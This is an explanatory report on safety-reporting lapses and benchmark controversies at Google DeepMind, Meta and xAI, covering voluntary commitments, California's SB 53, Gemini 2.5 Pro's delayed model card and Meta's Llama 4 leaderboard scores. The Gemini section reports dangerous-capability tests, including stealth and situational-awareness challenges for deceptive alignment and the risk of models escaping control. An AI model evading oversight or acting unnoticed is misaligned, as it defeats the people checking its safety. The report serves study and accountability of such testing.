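# Documented safety lapses at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

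## What the three companies promised and who owns them

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few organisations that build the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, Meta's AI lab is part of an advertising company, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has belonged to the rocket maker SpaceX since February 2026. All three have publicly promised to test their models for danger and to be open about how they do it. In 2025 and 2026 critics accused them of releasing models with late or thin safety information, misleading the public about performance, and releasing products that hurt people. Seven of these cases are documented well enough to compare.

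Whether a company broke a promise depends on what it had promised, and the texts are looser than much of the press coverage suggests.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. There is no agreed technical test for this. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Under the Seoul definition, a developer can argue that its model fell just short. California's threshold is more precise, but outsiders usually cannot check whether a model meets it, and it will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

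A safety report describes how a developer built and tested a model and why it judged the model safe to release. Developers call these reports model cards or system cards. The reports range from a few pages to a few hundred.

For severe risks, the most important part of a safety report is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape human control. Testers might give the model hacking tasks on a sealed network, or ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would need, and then compare its results with those of human experts. When a government institute or another outside group runs these tests, it is called external testing. The results mean little until the developer has decided what level of ability would call for new safeguards or a halt. Companies publish those levels,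 and what they will do when a model reaches them, in a policy called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, covers a dozen such policies, including Meta's and xAI's.

A system prompt is standing instructions an operator gives a model before it reads the user's message. Because the prompt is ordinary text, an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the chatbot's behaviour may change for every user at once. A safety report written at release can therefore go out of date the first time someone edits the prompt.

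### The White House and G7 texts

The first promises date from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. xAI, which Musk had unveiled earlier that month, was not among them.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report would include the safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly disclose them. It would also cover important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies set no deadline for these reports,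 and the White House created no mechanism to check compliance.

The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, practically every flagship model of 2025 is in scope. If the frontier moves, a company owes a report only for a model that beats everything already on the market, not for one that merely catches up with its rivals. The ambiguity therefore benefits companies that trail the leaders more. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) assumed that the frontier moves and still thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a report, was almost certainly covered.

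The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. A signatory could now argue that state law has already released it from the commitments.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed in October 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. Under its third action, organisations should publish transparency reports on all new significant releases, with details of safety evaluations and adversarial testing, and keep those reports up to date. The G7 dropped the White House text's condition that a model must exceed the existing frontier, so on paper the code covers more releases. Neither text sets a deadline for publishing the reports.

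It is harder to establish who accepted the code. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a scheme under which organisations report how they apply the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in the first round of reports, but not Meta or xAI. Meta and xAI are also missing from the OECD's running table, whose latest entry dates from 19 November 2026. Two American rows in that table don't name an organisation, but both are probably Google's, because one dates from April 2025, when Google filed.

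Filing with the OECD is weak evidence of good conduct, because the OECD publishes submissions without reviewing or verifying them. Organisations use the submissions to describe their general practices and need not include a safety report on any particular model.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the only early text that Google, Meta and xAI have all signed. They had 16 signatories on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, according to that day's UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the landing page for the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some press reports misdate the summit, including Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025),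 which puts it in February 2024. Nolan and Kahn had given the correct month in the same magazine in April 2025.

The signatories' most concrete promise was to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

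What they promised about individual models is vaguer. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy archive's copy of the UK text, has the relevant language in three places:

- In the preamble, the companies affirm a list of current best practices. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
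- In clause VII they promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the preceding six clauses, which deal with risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and internal accountability. They may hold back whatever would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".
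- In clause VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models. The external actors include governments, academics, civil society and the public.

These commitments don't include a promise to publish a safety report on the day of release. The preamble comes closest, but it sets no date, required format or minimum content. Clause VII allows exceptions, and each company decides when they apply. Even the duty to inform governments is open-ended. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that gap, starting from the signatories' promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate".

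Clause VIII is firmer. Because of the words "if at all", a company that uses no outside testers can keep the promise by saying so, but not by staying silent. The clause does not specify whether a company must give an explanation for every model or only a general account of how it works with outsiders. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) takes the stricter view and treats Google's silence about government testing of one model as an explicit breach. That reading fits the clause's purpose, but the wording does not require it. The clause also does not require a company to name its testers.

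### What counts as deployment

The signatories promised in clause I to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy".

The omission matters because companies rarely release a model in one step. Staff use it first, then selected customers. Often the company then opens it to anyone with an account, under a label such as "experimental" or "preview". General availability may come weeks later and may change little beyond pricing and support. A company that counts only the last step as deployment can give millions of people access to a model and still say that its safety report is not yet due. When Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it gave the "experimental" label as its reason.

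The staged approach does not fit every product. A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a report published after release is too late to inform the decision to release it. The operator of a chatbot inside a social network may change the system prompt many times without releasing a new model, and the Seoul signatories did not settle whether a rewritten prompt requires a new assessment.

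It is therefore hard to prove that a late report violated the wording of the Seoul commitments, but much easier to argue that it defeated their purpose, because people outside the company need the information when they start relying on the model.

### Who owns the three developers

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. It ran DeepMind alongside its own research group, Google Brain, until April 2023, when it merged the two into Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Google, a subsidiary of the holding company Alphabet, owns most of what a model developer would otherwise have to buy or negotiate for. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and can put a new model into its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android phones.

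Meta built its AI lab internally, starting with a research group in 2013, when the company was still called Facebook. In 2025 it reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. The company writes the rules for its AI assistant and also sells advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people use the assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

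xAI has changed hands, and legal form, more than once. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. It dropped that status in May 2024, the same month in which it signed the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought the combined business in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. The unit later took the name SpaceXAI.

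These dates limit what ownership can explain. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab were parts of large corporations throughout 2025 and 2026. xAI was a separate company under Musk's control until March 2025, when it became half of a group that also included the social network X. It became a unit of SpaceX in February 2026. If a larger business contributed to the Grok controversies of mid-2025, it was therefore X, because SpaceX did not yet own xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious comparisons, have large corporate investors and cloud suppliers but no parent company.

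### Three kinds of lapse

The seven cases involve different failures, and a company can commit one without the others.

Critics have complained of late or missing safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Meta's models from Llama 4 onwards. The harm is indirect, since a model may be safe even if its report is late. But until the report appears, nobody outside the company can tell, and the company has one less reason to finish its tests before launch.

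The Llama 4 case concerns misleading performance claims involving LMArena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Customers and rival developers rely on such rankings. A company that games one misleads them about its model's quality, which is a different offence from concealing a danger.

Harmful output covers Meta's chatbot rules on romantic talk with children, Grok's antisemitic posts and Grok's sexualised images of real people. Identifiable people were at risk or already hurt, and publishing a model card on time would not necessarily have helped them. The voluntary commitments contain little on this subject. The White House commitments include protecting children, mostly through research and the work of the companies' trust and safety teams. The Seoul commitments focus on severe risks, and a chatbot can seriously harm one person without coming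 close to that threshold.

### What has become law

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under the Act as passed, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

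The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google signed all three, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a detailed risk report by the time they put a model on the market. The full report goes to the regulator, so xAI could keep this promise and the public might still see little of the report.

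| Voluntary text | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Committed, and filed a report | No filing under its name | No filing under its name |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Signed in full | Declined | Signed the safety and security chapter |

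California went further on publication with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers justified it in the bill by noting that the big developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A frontier developer must now publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains this information meets the requirement.

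SB 53 also defines "deploy", which the Seoul signatories did not. It means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. That exception seems unlikely to cover a public "experimental" release if anyone can open an account and use the model for everyday work, though a company might argue that its users are testers.

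The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of their affiliates. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Google and Meta far exceed the threshold. xAI might once have argued that its own sales were too small, but SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the total, and probably would have before the purchase too, since Musk controlled both companies. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that affiliates could include major investors. That reading would extend the heavier duties to smaller developers with rich backers, but the definition requires control, which a minority stake does not usually confer.

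SB 53 came too late for the model releases of spring and summer 2025, and it addresses mainly one of the three kinds of lapse. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. That definition does not cover a chatbot that flirts with a child. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own framework, so the ban does not cover a boast about a leaderboard. Other laws may apply to those cases.

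Illinois has followed California with its own frontier AI safety law, SB 315, and New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind anyone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure statements to the state and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits do not begin until 1 January 2028.

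Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition of an affiliate as California's law. An earlier, engrossed version also has the same revenue threshold, nearly the same definition of deployment and the same duty to publish at or before release. Under that version, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, with no financial interest on either side, and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor would see unredacted documents and could therefore check a safety report against the underlying records. Neither the Seoul signatories nor California's lawmakers provided for such an outside check.

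## Gemini 2.5 Pro's release before its safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. It said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and results on dangerous capabilities after 34 days. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their accusation is better supported on outside testing than on the delay.

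### The first three weeks

Within days, Google made the model available to all free Gemini users. TIME reported in August 2025 that they numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google said on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model. Google did not answer the reporters' question about whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had examined the model, although it had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

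Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a fuller defence in an interview with TechCrunch on 3 April. Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, but that this was an experimental release. Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, Doshi said, and would publish a model card when the model went into production. But the model was available to every free user, so the release hardly seems limited.

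Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, after Google had changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview". The change meant little, because Google took the card's benchmark scores from the experimental version. Reporters have given the card's length as both six and eight pages. It has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last with only a few lines.

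One full page compares the model's benchmark scores with those of rivals. The safety results consist of five numbers, each a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for example, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the rates themselves, so readers could not tell how often the new model broke the rules. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

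The card contained almost no information about severe risks. Google listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among its pre-release tests but reported no results. It mentioned no outside testers and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the document "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report his two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its tests before the launch, or even by mid-April. Alternatively, it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and that a more complete report would come "once per model family",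 when the final version was ready.

### What the dangerous-capability tests found

Google released the missing results sooner than that, on 28 April, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version that included them. Some coverage omits this version, including Fortune's August article, which skips from the original April card to a longer report in late June. This makes the public's wait for the results look like three months, when it was nearly five weeks.

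Another edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, covers both the March model and a newer preview. It reports results using two terms from Google's framework. A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. An alert threshold is a lower level that Google sets so that it has warning well before a model reaches the critical one.

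| Domain | What Google tested | Result for the March model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions, and open-ended ones that experts graded | More accurate and detailed than earlier models, but no consistent help past the key bottlenecks |
| Cybersecurity | A new set of hacking tasks, plus an older suite | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard tasks in the new set |
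| AI research | Five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public benchmark | Usually well short of human experts, with occasional strong attempts |
| Deceptive alignment | Challenges in acting unnoticed and in understanding its own situation | Solved 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges |

The model did not reach any critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The critical level for cyberattacks is a reduction of tenfold or more in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach that level, and said it was testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. This was the most important safety finding about the model, and it was not public for the first five weeks that people could use the model.

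The card also has a gap on chemical weapons. Google's staff tested the model with multiple-choice questions about chemistry but ran no open-ended assessment of chemical risks. Google noted that outside testers had covered chemistry, but it reported only its internal results.

Neither edition dates the framework's dangerous-capability tests, but a change in wording may indicate when they took place. The April edition listed them among activities held "prior to release". The May edition dropped that phrase and moved the tests to a separate section, which explained that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given Google confidence about Gemini 2.5. This reasoning relies on Google's alert thresholds, which are low enough that, if one model stays below a threshold, Google can assume that no model it builds before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the critical level. It can then release a new model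 based on its predecessor's results.

Bankston's first explanation may therefore have been right, even if Google did not regard the matter as a lapse. One weakness of the method is that it assumes fairly steady progress, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than its predecessors at medium-difficulty hacking tasks. The safety margin was wide enough this time, but outsiders could judge that only after Google published the scores.

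Even the published figures changed between the April and May editions. The same model's improvement on image prompts fell from 4.2 percentage points to 0.8, while its improvement on text prompts rose from 3.6 to 7.0. Google attributed the differences to better evaluations and warned against comparing the two sets. For AI research, the May edition reports an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human-written solution, but also "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Google had recalculated the 0.73 for that edition and may have forgotten to update the other.

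The promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family and came out in June, about three months after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then, Google had published its main findings on dangerous capabilities. Fortune describes the report as arriving months after the full version of the model, which cannot be right, because Google was still calling the model a preview on 9 May.

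### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

The campaign group PauseAI organised the political response. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* advertised a protest for 30 June 2025, and on 29 August its British branch, PauseAI UK, released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The 60 signatories came from both houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. The letter, published as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories.

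The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that test the model, and say exactly when they do so.

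The letter is unfair in saying that a month after launch "only a minimal 'model card' appeared". That describes the card of 16 April, but the letter does not mention the 17-page version Google had published by 28 April. The letter is right that neither version had any substantive detail about outside evaluations.

Google denied the charge. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. They added that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", as part of the development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting processes, which it described as transparent. Neither outlet reported a response to the three demands.

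Google gave TIME the answer it had not given in April, saying that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March.

AISI did not see Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public did, though people who read Google's statement that the institute checks models "as part of our development process" will probably assume it did. The statement is accurate only if development continues while the public is using the model, which was roughly Doshi's position in April.

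Outside testing before release can delay or change a launch. Testing afterwards can still help, because Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but people are exposed to any risks in the meantime. TIME did not report when the three private groups got access. Some of Google's critics infer that nobody outside the company tested the model before release. That is plausible, since a government institute would be an obvious early tester, but nobody has shown it.

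### The charge against the Seoul text

The experimental release was clearly a deployment in the ordinary sense of the word. Anyone could use the model for real work, and by mid-April Google was also promoting it to American college students. The preview's usage limits, which are Google's best argument to the contrary, reduced how much each person could do with the model but did not make any dangerous answer less dangerous. The Seoul text does not define "deployment", so Google could adopt its own meaning, but it could not reasonably expect the public to share it.

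If the release was a deployment, clause I required Google to assess the model's risks first. Google had tested the model's handling of harmful content internally before launch. It had assessed severe risks only if test results for Gemini 2.0 can count as an assessment of Gemini 2.5, which the clause does not rule out. Companies are expected to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so outside testing may begin after launch. PauseAI alleges only that Google violated the spirit of this clause, and that seems about right.

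Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices and often criticises them, objected to the lawmakers' letter partly because the promise of public reporting has no deadline and Google had published its results by then. The obvious reply is that people take such a promise to mean reporting in time to be useful, and that a company wanting an extra month could have written that into the promise. A launch-day deadline could push safety staff to rush their tests, which is a reason to allow a short, announced delay, but Google had announced no date.

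Google's position is weakest on clause VIII, which covers outsiders' role in assessing risks. The updated card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, which the clause permits. But reporters asked Google directly about government testers in early April, and it did not answer until the end of August. According to PauseAI, none of the documents Google published in between settled the question either. The clause's loose wording gives Google a defence against PauseAI's charge of an explicit breach, but a weak one, because the clause would mean very little if a company could refuse for nearly five months to say whether a government had tested its leading model.

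Stein-Perlman also thought the lawmakers had picked the wrong target. He ranked Google third at worst among AI companies in publishing evaluation results, and Meta and xAI far lower. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from July, supports a high placing for Google. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed, below Anthropic's, which it rated highly detailed, but well above that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had reported nothing. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had other companies in mind too and had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

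The ranking is a fair point about priorities, but it does not rebut the charge. Stein-Perlman conceded this after PauseAI's supporters pointed out that AISI had received access late, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied.

### Gemini 3, 3.5 and 4

Google published safety documents more promptly after the spring of 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer. Google published a model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on launch day, 18 November 2025, and a separate report on severe risks the same month.

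Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is the fullest of these documents. It covers the same four domains as the Gemini 2.5 card, plus harmful manipulation, which Google had added to its framework that September. Besides reporting scores, Google described scenarios in which a model might contribute to severe harm and tried to estimate how bad each would be, though it warned that such estimates are "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists.

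Google published less safety information about later models. An online post in July 2026 complained that Google had published nothing for Gemini 3.5 comparable to its 26-page report on Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, where the company collects its full safety reports, supports this complaint. In late July 2026, it listed a report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3.5 did have a model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), dated May, two months before the complaint. But its section on severe risks is only a few sentences long. Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, and judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to those risks. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google ran extra tests in that domain. It reported, without giving scores, that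 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was not clearly stronger than 3.5 Flash, even though Flash models are the smaller, cheaper members of each Gemini generation. This weakens the usual case for relying on the larger model's results. By Google's figures, 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% on a test of coding in a computer terminal, against 70.3% for 3.1 Pro, and 83.6% against 78.2% on a test of using software tools over many steps. It did worse on two tests of academic and abstract reasoning. Skill at operating a computer is directly relevant to hacking, and probably to escaping human control. Google's judgement may still be correct, but readers can't verify it from the model card.

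Readers also have to follow references from one model card to another. Google refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for 3.5 Flash's training data and known limitations, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in turn refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies and evaluation approach.

This is consistent with Google's April 2025 promise to publish a full report once per model family. Google counts 3.5 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series, which has a full report. When Google announced the policy, Bankston worried about what it would mean for later variants, since a modified model can behave quite differently from the original. By the summer of 2026, Google had gone several releases without a new full report.

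Part of the reason is that Google had not released a new flagship. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, noted in early September that the next top-level model had still not been released. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no entry for a Gemini 3.5 Pro. The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the first and last of the four, are dated 106 days apart, which suggests that Google published them on launch day. Google had also tested at least one of the four separately. In an August card for its audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) reported evaluating Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro for severe risks. Neither had reached a critical level or any of the "tracked" capability levels that Google had added to its framework in April.

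The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026. Google lists only the date of each card's latest update, so the date does not show whether a report was on time. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after the card's first version. As of 23 November 2026, the list had no separate entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored in October. Google sometimes covers two models with one card and may have done so here. If it did not, and Carbon had already been released publicly, the missing report would be a problem under California's SB 53 as well as under Google's voluntary promise.

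## The Llama 4 leaderboard controversy

On 5 April 2025, eleven days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. It prominently advertised Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, which was enough for second place. However, Meta had earned that score with a different version of Maverick, and the released version ranked 32nd.

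### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, calculates its scores from visitors' blind votes between pairs of answers. Visitors can also declare a tie.

LMArena scores models with the Bradley-Terry method because counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. The method, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes in its critique of the site, finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. It can therefore compare two models that never faced each other, as long as other match-ups link them. Many people still call the results "Elo" scores, after the chess rating system that LMArena used at first.

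Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If A and B are the scores of two models, the share of votes that the first should win against the second is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 70% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 20-point lead can move a model up several places, yet a user would hardly notice the difference.

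Voters also reward things other than accuracy. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis for LMArena by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, estimated how much an answer's style affects its chances of winning a vote. Length had more than five times the weight of any other feature measured. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for tone and formatting. Long answers may deserve some of their advantage, because they can also be better answers, and the analysis could not fully separate length from quality.

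### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited the 1417 score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick quickly took second place.

Users soon noticed that the released model behaved differently from the one on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

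The 30-place difference between the experimental and released versions probably meant a gap of more than 100 points. In a March 2025 experiment, Singh and colleagues found nine other models on LMArena between two image-reading models whose scores were 38 points apart. At that density, 30 places would span about 115 points, and more if the top models were further apart. With a gap of 100 to 150 points, voters would prefer the experimental version to the released one in 64% to 70% of direct comparisons.

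Style explains only part of the experimental version's success. LMArena's style control setting is meant to remove the effects of length and formatting from the scores. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Chen and colleagues found that it also did worse when they added corrections for tone and emojis. These corrections are rough, but they suggest that Meta had done more than make the answers longer.

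The released Maverick was better than its 32nd-place ranking suggests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at the time of its release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a recent model from DeepSeek. The Decoder, which reported the 32nd place, cautioned that the score differences were often marginal and that some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

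Meta also advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but outside tests cast doubt on this. Meta's evidence was mainly tests of whether the model could retrieve a detail from a long text. The website Fiction.live instead tested whether models understood long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's claim may have been literally true, because a model can find a sentence in a long document without following the plot. But a customer who wanted to analyse long documents would have expected much more.

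### Why private testing inflates scores

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, the dispute expanded from Meta's entry to LMArena's rules. Singh and colleagues collected data on about 2 million match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 match-ups from the live site in early 2025 to identify which companies were testing unreleased models under code names.

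"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image-reading models, for a total of 43. The paper found none from academic labs. LMArena let developers withdraw these variants without publishing their scores, so a company could test many and put only its favourite on the public leaderboard.

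This can inflate a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 1300. LMArena has a limited number of votes on each, so the measured scores scatter around 1300. If the standard error is 10 points, about two thirds of them will fall between 1290 and 1310. But the highest of the 27 will, on average, be about two standard errors too high, at around 1320. If the company publishes only that score, it gains about 20 points without improving its model.

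A standard error of 10 points is realistic for an LMArena score. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model to LMArena twice, under two names, and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that the scores of the two identical entries did not differ meaningfully because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose among many noisy results benefits from those that are high by chance.

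LMArena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but they give it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on the assumed spread of the simulated scores. In LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the gain was around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive. In the example above, if LMArena collected as many new votes on the winning variant as it already had, the score would fall from about 1320 to about 1310.

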